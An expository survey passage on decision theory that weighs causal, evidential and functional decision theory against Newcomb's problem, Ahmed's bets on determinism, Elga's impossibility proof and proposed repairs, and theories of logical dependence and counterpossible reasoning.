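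Foreknowledge can also make CDT's advice unstable. A pauper must fight a battle and can spend his savings on armor, which would raise his chance of survival from 10% to 90%. An oracle tells him that he will survive, but not whether he will buy the armor. Lewis found this case harder than Newcomb's problem. In a 1982 letter quoted by Bourne and Caddick Bourne, he wrote, "I have no idea—there are excellent reasons both ways."

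Gallow gives survival a value of 10 and the savings a value of 1. If the pauper is going to buy the armor, he will survive without his savings, for a value of 10, whereas going without the armor would have had an expected value of 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. If he isn't going to buy it, he will survive with his savings, for a value of 11, whereas buying it would have had an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. So under CDT he should buy the armor if he is more than 20% confident that he will, and otherwise save his money. Gallow considers this a real problem for CDT but not a new one, since CDT's recommendation already depends on the agent's predictions in cases like Death in Damascus. An evidential reasoner would save the money, because 11 is more than 10.

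Gallow shows that someone who already knows what her choice influences can use news from the future without giving up CDT. But he stipulates that the sticker doesn't influence Santa, and Price and Liu don't think causal theorists are entitled to stipulate this in cases where acting on the correlation would make people richer. Gallow's test of asking a better-informed observer won't persuade them either, because the observer's knowledge removes the evidence that makes the sticker attractive.

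### Where the direction comes from

In *Causal Fictionalism*, Eagle (2023) explains why the basic laws of physics don't by themselves settle what a choice influences. They constrain what came before a given state just as much as what comes after it, so anyone who wants to infer causes from the laws has to add the assumption that causes come first. The laws also don't connect one small event to another, as a choice is connected to its effect. According to relativity, fixing what happens at one place and time takes the state of a whole region at an earlier time, including everything that could have interfered, which is more than anyone could manipulate.

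But everyday processes do have a direction. Dummett imagines a world where everything runs backward, watched by intelligent trees that can never act. An apple starts rolling along the ground, picks up speed, bounces, and fastens itself to a branch. The trees couldn't explain this by earlier events, because it would seem a coincidence that the ground pushed the apple to exactly the right place. They would do better to explain earlier events by later ones. Dummett concludes that even observers who never act could discover which way causation runs, and that it runs forward in our world because of how things happen in it.

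In *Time and Chance* (2000), the philosopher David Albert tries to explain why influence runs forward in time without assuming that causes come before their effects. He adds two assumptions to the laws of physics. The first, which he calls the Past Hypothesis, is that the universe began in a state of very low entropy (roughly, a highly ordered one). The second is a probability distribution over the exact arrangements of particles that could have made up that state.

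Albert uses balls moving on a frictionless table to illustrate how knowledge of an earlier state can make influence lopsided. Suppose we know that one ball was moving ten seconds ago. If it is now at rest, it must have hit something. Given its earlier motion, we can infer from its present motion whether it has had a collision, and changing the other balls now would make no difference to that. But whether it will have a collision in the next ten seconds depends on where all the balls are and how they are moving. So there are many more ways to influence its future collisions than its past ones. For the universe as a whole, the Past Hypothesis plays the role of our knowledge about the earlier time.

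Barry Loewer developed this into an account of what depends on a decision, in *Counterfactuals and the Second Law* (2007). We hold all the large-scale features of the present world fixed and change only the decision, which Loewer treats as a tiny event in the brain. Then we ask how probable various outcomes are, given the laws and Albert's two assumptions. The money in Newcomb's box and the letter in Dummett's unopened envelope are large-scale features of the present, so they stay the same whichever decision we suppose. This procedure supports two-boxing and keeping quiet.

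But the procedure doesn't hold the past itself fixed, so it allows some influence on past events that have left no other large-scale trace. Mathias Frisch gives the example of a pianist who knows a piece so well that he reliably plays the correct ending each time a passage repeats. He can't remember whether he has already played the first ending, but if he now plays the second, he almost certainly has. If nothing else in the room records what he played, then on Loewer's account his having played the first ending depends on his present decision. Albert accepts that a little influence of this kind is possible. Loewer replies that influence on the past rarely amounts to control, because we usually don't know which past differences go with which decisions, though the pianist does seem to know this.

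On this account, influence mostly runs forward, with exceptions that depend on what traces remain. The account also gives causal theorists a definition of influence that mentions neither rational choice nor the order of cause and effect. But it doesn't fully answer Price and Liu. A participant in Newcomb's problem knows only some of the large-scale features of the present, and the contents of the box aren't among them. An evidential reasoner would hold fixed only the features she knows. Albert and Loewer can explain why we so rarely find useful correlations between our choices and the past, but someone who did find one would still need a reason to ignore it.

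### Causes as means

In *Causation as a Secondary Quality* (1993), Peter Menzies and Price propose that one event causes another if bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about the second. On this view, an agent should care about causes because they are by definition what she can use to get what she wants. Causes normally come before their effects because we normally act for the sake of later events. If it ever made sense to act for the sake of an earlier event, that would be a case of backward causation.

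The obvious objection is that "bringing about" means causing, so the definition is circular. Menzies and Price reply with a comparison to color. We can explain red by saying that red things look red to us, and people can learn what "looks red" means by seeing red things, without first being given a definition. Similarly, they think, everyone knows from early childhood what it is like to achieve one thing by doing another, and we can learn what "bringing about" means from this experience without a general notion of cause.

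This may explain how we acquire the notion of causation, but it is less clear that it explains what causation is. Nobody can bring about an earthquake by moving continental plates, yet the movement of plates causes earthquakes. Menzies and Price say that such cases resemble ones we can control, such as seismologists' small models. Woodward objects that a model is relevant only if its parts influence one another as the parts of the real thing do, which brings causation back into the definition. Cartwright's example raises a similar worry, since the oil on the swamps would have reduced malaria even if nobody had wanted it to.

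In Price's later, probabilistic version, B depends causally on A if an expert agent would treat A as evidence for or against B when working out the evidential value of "bringing it about that A". The definition still uses "bringing it about", but now only for the agent's own act.

This version also has to deal with the gene that causes both smoking and cancer. Price agrees that it would be idiotic to say that a smoker can cause herself to lack a gene. He relies on the tickle defense to argue that her own choice gives her no evidence about her genes, so his account shares that defense's weakness. If the correlation persisted among people who knew themselves as well as anyone can, Price would have to say either that they influence their genes or that a rational choice need not depend on what it would cause. Paul Horwich, another defender of EDT, says that such cases are too unrealistic for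 our intuitions about them to carry much weight, but Price relies on Newcomb's problem, which is also unrealistic.

### What a choice could do to the past

Anyone who rejects the causal argument for two-boxing has to say how the agent's choice is related to a prediction that has already been made. The choice cannot change the prediction in the sense of making a predictor who expected two-boxing have expected one-boxing all along. Dummett distinguishes changing the past in this impossible sense from affecting it. A father hears on the radio that his son's ship sank two hours ago and that there were few survivors, and he prays that his son is one of them. He is asking God to have saved his son at the time, knowing that this prayer would come. Some theologians call such a prayer blasphemous because they think it asks God to alter what has happened, but the father isn't asking God to make a drowned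 man not have drowned. We don't change the future in the impossible sense either. Someone who takes shelter from a bomb doesn't turn a death that was going to happen into one that wasn't.

A one-boxer who follows Dummett or Price can say that her choice brought about the prediction, but she has to explain what would happen if people looked in the box first and tried to prove the predictor wrong. An evidential reasoner who follows Ahmed doesn't need backward causation, because she can say that her choice had no influence on the prediction and is only evidence of it. People who look first are no problem for her, because once they have looked, their choice gives them no further evidence about the prediction. She does have to defend acting for the sake of evidence about something she cannot affect.

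A functional reasoner holds that the same computation is behind both the prediction and the choice, and that its result is no more tied to a date than the sum of two numbers. She relies on neither influence on the past nor evidence about it. But she has to explain how someone who starts thinking today can settle the result of a computation that the predictor finished yesterday.

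## What depends on a choice if the laws are deterministic?

A causal reasoner holds fixed whatever her choice does not influence, which seems to include the distant past and the laws of nature. If the laws are deterministic, she cannot hold both fixed while considering different choices, because the laws and the complete state of the world at any one time together entail everything that happens at every other time, including what she chooses. So any world in which she chooses differently has a different past or different laws.

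Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, presents this as a puzzle about blinking. Suppose that the laws are deterministic and that you did not blink while reading the last sentence. Three claims about what would have happened if you had blinked all seem true:

- The distant past would have been the same.
- The laws of nature would still have held.
- Anything that follows from what would have been true would also have been true.

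But the past and the laws entail that you did not blink. So if you had blinked, you would not have blinked, which is absurd. At least one of the three claims must be false. Lewis rejected the claim about the laws by allowing a small miracle shortly before the blink. Dorr rejects the claim about the past, and Gallow rejects the claim about what follows.

The puzzle doesn't matter for most decisions, because people rarely care how particles were arranged long ago or whether a law fails in someone's brain. But Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, devised bets for which it does matter.

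### Ahmed's bets

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, an agent is certain that the laws are deterministic and that she is still free to raise or lower her hand. Let P be the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that she now lowers her hand. Each movement commits her to a bet on P:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
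| Raise hand | $10 | −$1 |
| Lower hand | $1 | −$10 |

If she lowers her hand, P is true and she gains $1. If she raises it, P is false and she loses $1. She knows this in advance, so it seems obvious that she should lower her hand.

But whether P is true depends only on the state of the world millions of years ago, which she does not influence. Raising her hand is $9 better than lowering it whether or not P is true. If her probability for P is p, the causal expected value is 11p − 1 for raising her hand and 11p − 10 for lowering it. Under CDT, she should therefore choose the bet she is certain to lose. The calculation gives weight to the $10 prize, though she could win it only by raising her hand after a past that determined her to lower it, which would break the actual laws.

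The bet resembles Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, and a two-boxer might accept the loss for the same reason. Ahmed replies that many thoughtful people take both boxes even when the predictor cannot err, but everyone he asked about this bet, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, preferred to lower the hand. Advice for people who believe in perfect predictors is also easier to dismiss than advice for people who believe in determinism.

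A causal theorist could say instead that nobody is free under deterministic laws, so CDT gives no advice. Ahmed answers with a bet in which the laws are chancy rather than deterministic. Let Q describe some past state, and suppose the laws make Q 20% likely if an agent raises her hand and 80% likely if she lowers it. Raising pays $3 if Q is true and −$1 if it is false, while lowering pays $1 and −$3. Raising is $2 better in each case, so under CDT she should raise her hand. Yet people who raise their hands lose an average of 20 cents, and people who lower them gain an average of 20 cents.

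In Ahmed's other case, an agent bets on the laws themselves. She must either endorse or deny a deterministic theory D, and she cares only about saying something true. She is 90% confident that D is true, so presumably she should endorse it.

Lewis's counterfactuals give a different result. Suppose that D is true and she is going to endorse it. If she had denied it, the past would have been the same and a small miracle would have made D false, so her denial would have been true. Now suppose that D is true and she is going to deny it. If she had endorsed it, a miracle would again have made D false, so her endorsement would have been false. Let her be equally likely to do either, whether or not D is true, and assume that if D is false, it would be false whatever she did. The expected values are then:

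- Endorse: 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45
- Deny: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55

So she should deny a theory that she thinks is 90% likely to be true.

### Elga's proof

Other versions of CDT may not handle such bets any better, because Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no theory of a very general kind can both endorse D and recommend taking two boxes in a related Newcomb problem. The proof covers every theory that evaluates an act A by supposing A, which turns the agent's probabilities into a new probability function P^A with P^A(A) = 1, and then averaging the values of the outcomes, weighted by P^A. These theories include EDT and those of Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper, Skyrms, Lewis and Joyce.

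Let D be the proposition that certain deterministic regularities are exceptionless laws of nature, and suppose that an agent is more than 50% confident of D. Let H be the proposition that the world was in a state at the first moment of 1900 that, together with D, entails that she now raises her hand. H describes only the past, so it could be true even if D were false. The agent is certain that she has no influence over whether D or H is true.

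In Problem 1, she endorses D by raising her hand and denies it by not raising it:

| Problem 1 | D is true | D is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | 1 | 0 |
| Don't raise it | 0 | 1 |

In Problem 2, she wants H to be true, which is worth M to her, and slightly prefers not to raise her hand, which is worth T. Both M and T are positive.

| Problem 2 | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | M | 0 |
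| Don't raise it | M + T | T |

If M is a million and T is a thousand, these are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem. H corresponds to a full box, and not raising her hand corresponds to taking both boxes. A causal theorist will want her to raise her hand in Problem 1 but not in Problem 2.

Her beliefs about D and H are the same in both problems. Let the letters below stand for the probabilities of the four combinations under each supposed act:

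| | D and H | D, not H | H, not D | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing she raises it | a | 0 | b | c |
| Supposing she doesn't | 0 | e | d | f |

The zeros mark impossible combinations. If D and H are both true, she raises her hand, and if D is true and H is false, she doesn't. The contradiction follows in seven steps:

1. Each row adds up to 1, so a + b + c = 1 and d + e + f = 1.
2. In Problem 1, raising her hand is worth a and not raising it is worth d + f. Raising is better only if d + f < a.
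3. In Problem 2, raising her hand is worth M(a + b). Not raising it is worth (M + T)d + Te + Tf, which equals Md + T by step 1. Not raising is better only if M(a + b) < Md + T.
4. Rearranging step 3 gives a + b − d < T/M.
5. A two-boxer gives the same answer however small T is compared with M. So a + b − d cannot be above zero, which means that a ≤ d − b.
6. Steps 2 and 5 together give d + f < d − b, and so b + f < 0.
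7. But b and f are probabilities, so their sum cannot be negative.

Two-boxing requires H to be no more likely if she raises her hand than if she doesn't. But if she doesn't raise it, H can be true only if D is false. So if this requirement is met, D is at least as likely to be false when she denies it as to be true when she endorses it. Therefore, no single way of supposing an act supports both the natural bet on the laws and two-boxing.

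She also cannot keep her probabilities for both D and H when she supposes that she raises her hand. Suppose she is 90% confident of D and 50% confident of H. If she kept both probabilities, she would give D 90% and not-H 50%. These add up to 140%, so the probability that D and not-H are both true would have to be at least 40%. But if both are true, she doesn't raise her hand, which contradicts the supposition. Elga proves that the same conflict arises whenever D is more than 50% likely.

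The table below shows what happens when she holds only one of them fixed. She is again 90% confident of D, and she is as likely to raise her hand as not, whether or not D is true. If D is false, H is equally likely to be true or false, and neither D nor H would change with her act.

| | D and H | D, not H | H, not D | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it, past fixed | 45% | 0% | 5% | 50% |
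| Doesn't, past fixed | 0% | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| Raises it, laws fixed | 90% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Doesn't, laws fixed | 0% | 90% | 5% | 5% |

If she holds the past fixed, H is 50% likely whatever she does, so she takes the extra T in Problem 2. But in Problem 1, denying D is 55% likely to be right and endorsing it only 45%. If she holds the laws fixed instead, she endorses D, which is 90% likely to be right. But H is 95% likely if she raises her hand and 5% likely if she doesn't, so with the usual prizes she one-boxes in Problem 2. Conditional probabilities give the same figures here as holding the laws fixed, so an evidential reasoner would also endorse D and one-box.

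### Fusco's shifting credences

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) accepts the algebra but denies that it refutes CDT. The proof assumes that the agent evaluates her options in both problems with the same credences. Fusco argues that once the agent learns the prizes, she starts to lean toward one act, which changes her credence in anything that act is evidence for. By the time she acts, her credences in the two problems may differ.

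In Fusco's example, an agent in Hoboken, New Jersey, can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if it predicted she would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it predicted she would go. From long habit, she is 75% confident that she will stay and that the predictor foresaw this. Staying is worth 0.75 × $10 = $7.50 and going is worth 0.25 × $15 = $3.75. She therefore leans toward staying, becomes more confident that the money is in Hoboken, and stays.

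She might instead face a Newcomb problem, in which the predictor has put $20 in her bank account if it forecast that she would stay, and she can collect $5 in Secaucus whatever it forecast. Going is $5 better either way, so she leans toward going and becomes confident that the predictor foresaw this. She therefore acts on different credences in the two problems, although she began both with the same ones.

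Fusco treats the laws as a predictor of this kind. In Problem 1, the agent becomes confident that she will raise her hand, and therefore that H is true. In Problem 2, she becomes confident that she won't, and therefore that H is false. Step 6 of the proof then fails because the letters stand for different numbers in the two problems.

But the inequality for Problem 1 still has to hold, and new credences alone can't ensure that. Suppose she has become certain that she will raise her hand and is still 90% confident of D. She must then be at least 90% confident of H. If she holds H fixed while supposing that she doesn't raise her hand, she has to suppose that D is false wherever H is true. Denying D is then at least 90% likely to be right, so endorsing D, which is 90% likely to be right, is no better. The same is true for any credences. Holding H fixed makes a + b equal to d, so a cannot be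 greater than d + f.

So Fusco's agent has to let the past vary with her act in Problem 1 and hold it fixed in Problem 2. Fusco declines to say whether the laws or the past would have been different if the agent had acted otherwise, and thinks the practical question does not depend on the answer. That is true in the New Jersey cases, because the money depends only on the forecast. But in Problem 1, the value of denying D depends on whether D would have been false.

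### Counterfactuals without miracles

According to Dorr, if you had blinked, history would have been different all the way back, but usually only very slightly until shortly before the blink. Those slight differences might involve only a few particles. We can therefore still rely on most of what we know about the past when we ask what would have happened.

*Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* points out that Dorr's counterfactuals, used in a theory like Gibbard and Harper's, give the answers Ahmed wants. If the agent had lowered her hand, the distant past would have been one that determined her to lower it, and she would have won $1. She can still take both boxes in an ordinary Newcomb problem, since a few displaced particles need not change what is in the box. But in Problem 2 she one-boxes. Elga mentions the defense that we can tolerate a strange verdict about someone with values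 as strange as caring so much about the exact state of the world in 1900.

Gallow has a bet that is harder for Dorr's approach. An agent is certain that the laws are deterministic and that the universe began in condition c. She can choose between two bets:

| | It began in c | It began some other way |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $10 | $0 |
| Bet B | $1 | $11 |

She should take bet A, since she is certain that it pays $10 and that bet B pays $1. But on Dorr's account, if she had chosen the other bet, the universe would have begun differently. So if she takes bet A and wins $10, she would have won $11 by taking bet B. If she takes bet B and wins $1, she would have won nothing by taking bet A. Either way bet B pays $1 more, so under CDT she should take it. Lewis's counterfactuals lead to the same mistake if we replace "It began in c" with "no miracle ever happens".

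It is also unclear whether a decision theory that uses Dorr's counterfactuals is still causal. If the past depends causally on the agent's act, then everything she does influences the distant past. If the dependence isn't causal, then the theory's recommendations are based on a non-causal dependence, and Ahmed objects to it for that reason.

Gallow keeps both claims that Lewis and Dorr disagree about. If the agent had chosen differently, there would have been no miracle and the initial conditions would have been the same, because she influences neither. She therefore takes bet A in both versions.

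Gallow avoids the contradiction by denying that if two things would have been true, whatever follows from them would also have been true. This is a serious drawback, because every possible world where she chooses differently has either a miracle or different initial conditions. He also cannot describe her suppositions with a single probability function of the kind that Elga's proof requires. The agent who is 90% confident of D and 50% confident of H can use those figures to value a bet on D alone or on H alone, but they do not determine the value of a bet on a combination, such as D being true and H false.

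What she holds fixed could instead depend on the context. Holguín and Teitel, in *On the plurality of counterfactuals*, argue that philosophers debating miracles ignore how much the meaning of counterfactuals varies with context. Elga suggests a theory on which she holds the laws fixed in Problem 1 and the past fixed in Problem 2, but notes that it would need a rule for decisions that combine the two problems.

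Fusco describes such a decision, in which one movement of the hand settles both bets. Suppose a correct verdict on D is worth $10,000 and the other prizes are those of Newcomb's problem. Nothing in the decision determines whether the agent should hold the past or the laws fixed. On the figures in the table above, keeping her hand down is better by $2,000 if she holds the past fixed, but raising it is better by $907,000 if she holds the laws fixed.

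### Kment's mixture of the two theories

Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, thinks an agent should never suppose away a fact that she is certain her choice does not affect. She should evaluate each act on the assumption that the unaffected facts leave room for it. Let R say that they leave room for A, and let F say that they determine whether she does A. Kment's theory is equivalent to this formula:

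- U(A) = P(F | R) × (evidential value of A given F) + P(not F | R) × (causal value of A given not F)

If she is certain that the unaffected facts determine her act, she follows EDT, and if she is certain that they don't, she follows CDT. Otherwise she takes a weighted average of the two. In Ahmed's bet on the past, this correctly makes lowering her hand worth $1 and raising it worth −$1.

We can also apply the theory to the agent in the table, assuming that the facts allow both acts if D is false. They allow her to raise her hand if D and H are both true (45%) or if D is false (10%). Endorsing D therefore has a 45/55 chance of being right, or about 82%, and denying it has a chance of about 18%. But H is about 91% likely if she raises her hand and 9% likely if she doesn't, so she one-boxes in Problem 2.

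The theory also changes the verdict in Newcomb's problem. An undecided participant who is certain that unaffected facts determine her choice should use the evidential values and take one box. If she thinks these facts only give one of her options a 99.99% chance, she should use the causal values and take both boxes. A tiny change in her beliefs about physics can therefore raise the value of one-boxing from $500,000 to $990,000.

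Kment replies that the jump is reasonable, because a chance of 99.99% leaves the other act possible and determinism does not. This explains the jump, but on this view someone facing the boxes must still first estimate how likely determinism is. Kment also has to give up the dominance principle that most two-boxers rely on, keeping only a restricted version.

Kment's theory does not always favor endorsing the laws that she thinks are probably true. Suppose she has three hypotheses about a deterministic theory L:

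| Probability | Is L true? | What the past and the laws imply |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Yes | She denies L |
| 10% | Yes | She endorses L |
| 30% | No | Either act is possible |

She is 70% confident of L. But the facts are compatible with endorsing it only on the last two hypotheses, so endorsing it is worth 10/40, or 25%. They are compatible with denying it on the first and last, so denying it is worth 30/90, or 33%. Kment thinks that on reflection she should deny L, but someone who found it obvious that she should endorse a theory she thinks likely may disagree.

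Joyce's narrower repair does worse in other cases. Joyce argues that if the laws determine an agent's act, one of her options is impossible and she is not really facing a decision, so she should consider only what happens if determinism is false. Kment objects with a choice between two bets. The first pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. The second costs $1,000,000 if determinism is true and pays $1 if it is false. On Joyce's reasoning, the agent should choose the second bet because it pays $1 more if determinism is false, even if she is nearly certain that determinism is true.

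Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, keep CDT but disregard any outcome that the agent is certain an act could produce only by breaking the laws. This handles Ahmed's bet on the past, since she could win by raising her hand only if the laws failed. Kment adds a coin tossed yesterday, with a 40% chance of heads. In his version, raising her hand wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads, and lowering it wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. If she raises her hand, P is false, so she wins only if the coin landed heads, a 40% chance. If she lowers it, P is true, so she wins if the coin landed tails, a 60% chance. But each act could win or lose without breaking any law, so Sandgren and Williamson's rule excludes nothing, and under their theory, as under standard CDT, she should raise her hand.

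### Is "outside her influence" still definite?

We can still say whether a single fact is outside an agent's influence. H is outside her influence because no chain of causes runs from her hand back to 1900. D is too, because moving her hand does not cause the laws to be what they are. Elga's proof does not undermine either claim.

If the laws are deterministic, an agent cannot consistently suppose that she acts differently while holding fixed everything outside her influence. Facts that are each outside her influence can together entail what she does, which is within her influence. Schwarz's *Decision-making under determinism* points out that the usual reason for holding a twin's past action fixed, that she has no causal control over it, applies equally to the laws.

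Kment also argues that an account of what an agent influences must distinguish between descriptions that are true in exactly the same possible worlds, which theories built from sets of possible worlds cannot do. Under determinism, the laws together with yesterday's complete state entail tomorrow's complete state, and the laws together with tomorrow's state entail yesterday's. A description of the laws and yesterday's state is therefore true in the same worlds as a description of the laws and tomorrow's state. Yet the first is outside the agent's influence, and the second may not be.

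So causal theorists need a rule for which facts an agent should hold fixed when she supposes that she acts differently, and the notion of influence does not provide one. Ordinary decisions rarely depend on the rule. In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the contents of the box and the laws do not entail the participant's choice, since the predictor could have made a mistake. She can suppose that a small miracle occurred in her brain or that particles were arranged slightly differently long ago, and either way the contents of the box are the same. The rule matters if she is certain that facts outside her influence guarantee a correct prediction. If she held all of those facts fixed, one-boxing would be worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. To defend two-boxing in that case, a causal theorist has to say which of those facts she should not hold fixed.

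## Can logical dependence replace causal dependence?

A functional reasoner thinks that when two calculators both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, their outputs depend on the sum itself. To make decisions based on this kind of dependence, she needs to know why their outputs match.

The calculators' shared history of human arithmetic and engineering might causally explain why their displays match. Yudkowsky and Soares remove that shared history by imagining the calculators on different sides of the universe, with humans and aliens having discovered arithmetic independently. We could still explain each display causally by tracing the signals from the keys through the circuits. But the displays' agreement would look like a coincidence until we added that both machines add correctly and that 6288 + 1048 is 7336.

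Philosophers of science would call this a non-causal explanation. Marc Lange's best-known example, in *Because Without Cause* (2016), is a mother who tries to share 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any. We can describe each attempt causally, but every attempt is bound to fail because 23 is not divisible by 3. Lange thinks such explanations work by showing that the outcome had to happen, with a necessity stronger than that of ordinary causal laws.

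Woodward and Alexander Reutlinger emphasize dependence instead. If the mother had had 24 strawberries, she could have succeeded, so her failure depends on the number. For Woodward, an explanation of this kind is causal only if an intervention could make the difference. The stability of the planets' orbits may depend on space having three dimensions, but nobody could intervene to add a fourth, so this explanation would not be causal. In Reutlinger's general theory of explanation, causal and non-causal explanations both describe what depends on what.

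This account only partly fits the calculator example. If someone had entered 6288 + 1049, both calculators would have shown 7337. As in the strawberry example, this changes the numbers but not the rules of arithmetic. But FDT requires an agent to keep the input the same and suppose that the function has a different output, as if 6288 + 1048 had been 7337. Neither the strawberry example nor the orbit example involves such a change.

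### Which way does the explanation run?

Explanations normally have a direction. The height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow, but not the reverse, even though we can calculate either from the other. Causation supplies the direction here, because the pole blocks the light, but non-causal explanations must get their direction from something else.

Carl Craver and Mark Povich raised this difficulty for Lange in 2017. Suppose a mother did share her strawberries equally among three children. The same arithmetic implies that she did not have 23. But sharing them equally doesn't explain why she didn't have 23, which probably has more to do with how many she picked. Lange replies that a mathematical explanation may rely only on facts that make up the task or arrangement we are asking about. The number of strawberries is part of the task of sharing them, but the equal shares are not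 part of how she came to have them.

On this view, the direction of dependence varies partly with the question asked. That may be acceptable in an explanation, but an agent who chooses by logical dependence needs to know what would change with her choice, and that shouldn't vary with how she words the question. It is also debatable whether functions are explanatorily prior to physical behavior. One could say that a calculator's physical behavior determines which function it computes. If it had shown 7337, the sum would have been the same and the calculator would have been broken.

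Vladimir Nesov, who writes about decision theory online, claims that causal explanations are a special case of acausal ones. An acausal explanation in this sense is any hypothesis or computation that accounts for what a thing is like, and the thing's actual history is only one such explanation. This covers the two calculators, because one computation accounts for both displays. But a single hypothesis might also account for a barometer's readings and the storms that follow them. Someone who wants to prevent a storm needs to know that holding the needle still won't help, and for that she needs the direction of dependence as well as a shared explanation.

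### Choosing the output of a function

FDT grew out of timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky set out in 2010. He imagined offering a causal reasoner two binding contracts. The first would commit her, before the prediction, to take one box in Newcomb's problem. The second would commit her, before the cancer spread, not to smoke in the lesion problem. She would accept the first, because it would greatly raise her chance of winning the million, and reject the second, because it would not improve her health. So the two problems differ in a way that matters even to a causal reasoner. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the difference to the predictor's model of her reasoning.

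Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, credit Yudkowsky and Spohn with discovering independently that an agent could vary the output of her algorithm instead of her physical act. Yudkowsky and Soares express the change by altering one term in the causal formula:

- CDT: choose the act a with the highest E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)
- FDT: choose the act a with the highest E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

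V is the value of the outcome, x is what the agent has observed, P is her probability distribution, and G is her graph. FDT(P, G, x) is a variable in that graph that represents the output of her decision procedure on those inputs. The procedure therefore has to refer to itself. This is harmless because it needs only a name for its output, not the output itself in advance.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, a causal reasoner's graph has one variable for her act and another for her twin's, and setting the first leaves the second alone, so she defects. A functional reasoner's graph also has a variable for the output of the procedure that both twins run, with an arrow to each act. She sets that variable and works out what follows:

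- Output "cooperate": both twins cooperate, and she gets $1,000,000.
- Output "defect": both twins defect, and she gets $1,000.

An evidential reasoner would reach the same two figures by conditioning on her act. But a functional reasoner counts only what depends on the output, so she can ignore a correlation between her act and a lesion.

All of this relies on the graph G. Pearl developed methods for inferring causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has comparable methods for logical arrows. Yudkowsky and Soares call this gap perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

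### Setting an act or setting a rule

In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) separate two ways in which FDT differs from CDT. In a mechanised graph, each ordinary variable has a second variable that determines how the first responds to its direct causes. For a choice, the second variable is the agent's decision rule, such as "take one box whatever I see". In Newcomb's problem, the forecast depends on this rule.

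A causal reasoner sets her act, given what she has observed, while a functional reasoner sets her rule without conditioning on her observations, an approach decision theorists call updateless. The functional reasoner's graph also includes logical dependence. An agent could adopt either change without the other, and MacDermott and colleagues compare the results. The middle column below covers a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, in which the predictor put the million in one box only if she expected the agent to take just that box on seeing the money there.

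| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Only the twin prisoner's dilemma separates updateless CDT from FDT. An agent can therefore take one box in Newcomb's problem without appealing to logical dependence, as long as her rule causally influenced the prediction and she treats the choice of rule as still open. Spohn treats an early decision in much the same way. The same objection applies, since the agent may start thinking about which rule to follow only after the prediction has been made.

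The twins are different because neither one's rule influences the other's. In a physical graph, their shared source code is a common cause of both rules, so changing how the code compiles on one machine would leave the other twin's rule the same. In a logical graph, setting the rule means changing how the code compiles wherever it runs, so the other twin's rule changes too.

We could in principle test the effects of a physical change by assigning acts at random to many similar agents, in a way no predictor could foresee, and recording the results. But nobody has described an experiment that would reveal what would happen if the same code compiled differently everywhere. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that functional reasoners can't yet say, even in principle, how to find out what they need to know. They think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. An agent needs only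 correlations to use it, and it seems to disagree with FDT only about cases like the smoking lesion, which may not be well defined. If they are right, people who like FDT's verdicts may not need a theory of logical dependence to reach them.

### Supposing the impossible

A functional reasoner has to suppose things that are logically impossible. If her procedure returns "cooperate" on certain inputs, there is no possible world in which it returns "defect" on them. Philosophers call a conditional that starts from an impossibility a counterpossible. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, all counterpossibles are true, so an agent who used his account would find that the option she is not going to choose would lead to every outcome at once.

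In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz reaches a similar result from how mathematicians reason. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and accept whatever follows, including a contradiction. An agent who supposed in this way that FDT recommended two-boxing, which it doesn't, could conclude that the opaque box would be empty, that it would contain a million dollars, and that it would contain a round square.

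Soares and Fallenstein describe how this problem arises in a formal version of updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT. The procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each one, it searches for an option such that "the agent chooses this option" provably implies "this outcome occurs", and it returns the first option it finds. Suppose we use it to evaluate a program that always returns "low", where "low" is worth 1, "medium" 2 and "high" 3. We can easily prove that the program does not return "medium", and a false statement implies anything, so "the program returns medium" implies that it gets 3. The search may therefore pick "medium" as the best option.

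The mistake cannot happen if the program being evaluated is the search procedure itself. If the procedure could prove that it would not choose some option, it would choose that option and make the proof's conclusion false, so no such proof exists in a consistent system. But Soares and Fallenstein don't think this fixes the general method, which still makes the mistake when evaluating the simple program.

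A more modest supposition would change one output and leave as much of the rest of mathematics alone as possible, but it is not obvious how much that is. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* considers the supposition that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. If subtraction works as usual, we can subtract 1048 from both sides and conclude that 6288 is not equal to itself. Or perhaps the rule for addition changes instead. An agent would need to know which of these to suppose before she could say what else would be different.

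Schwarz adds that the agent's probabilities would become incoherent, because she would presumably remain certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, which imply that her supposition is false. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a theorem of Joyce's about expected utility applies to FDT, but Schwarz points out that the theorem assumes coherent probabilities. He also asks whether the agent should hold fixed what FDT recommends in other decisions. If she doesn't, she might choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

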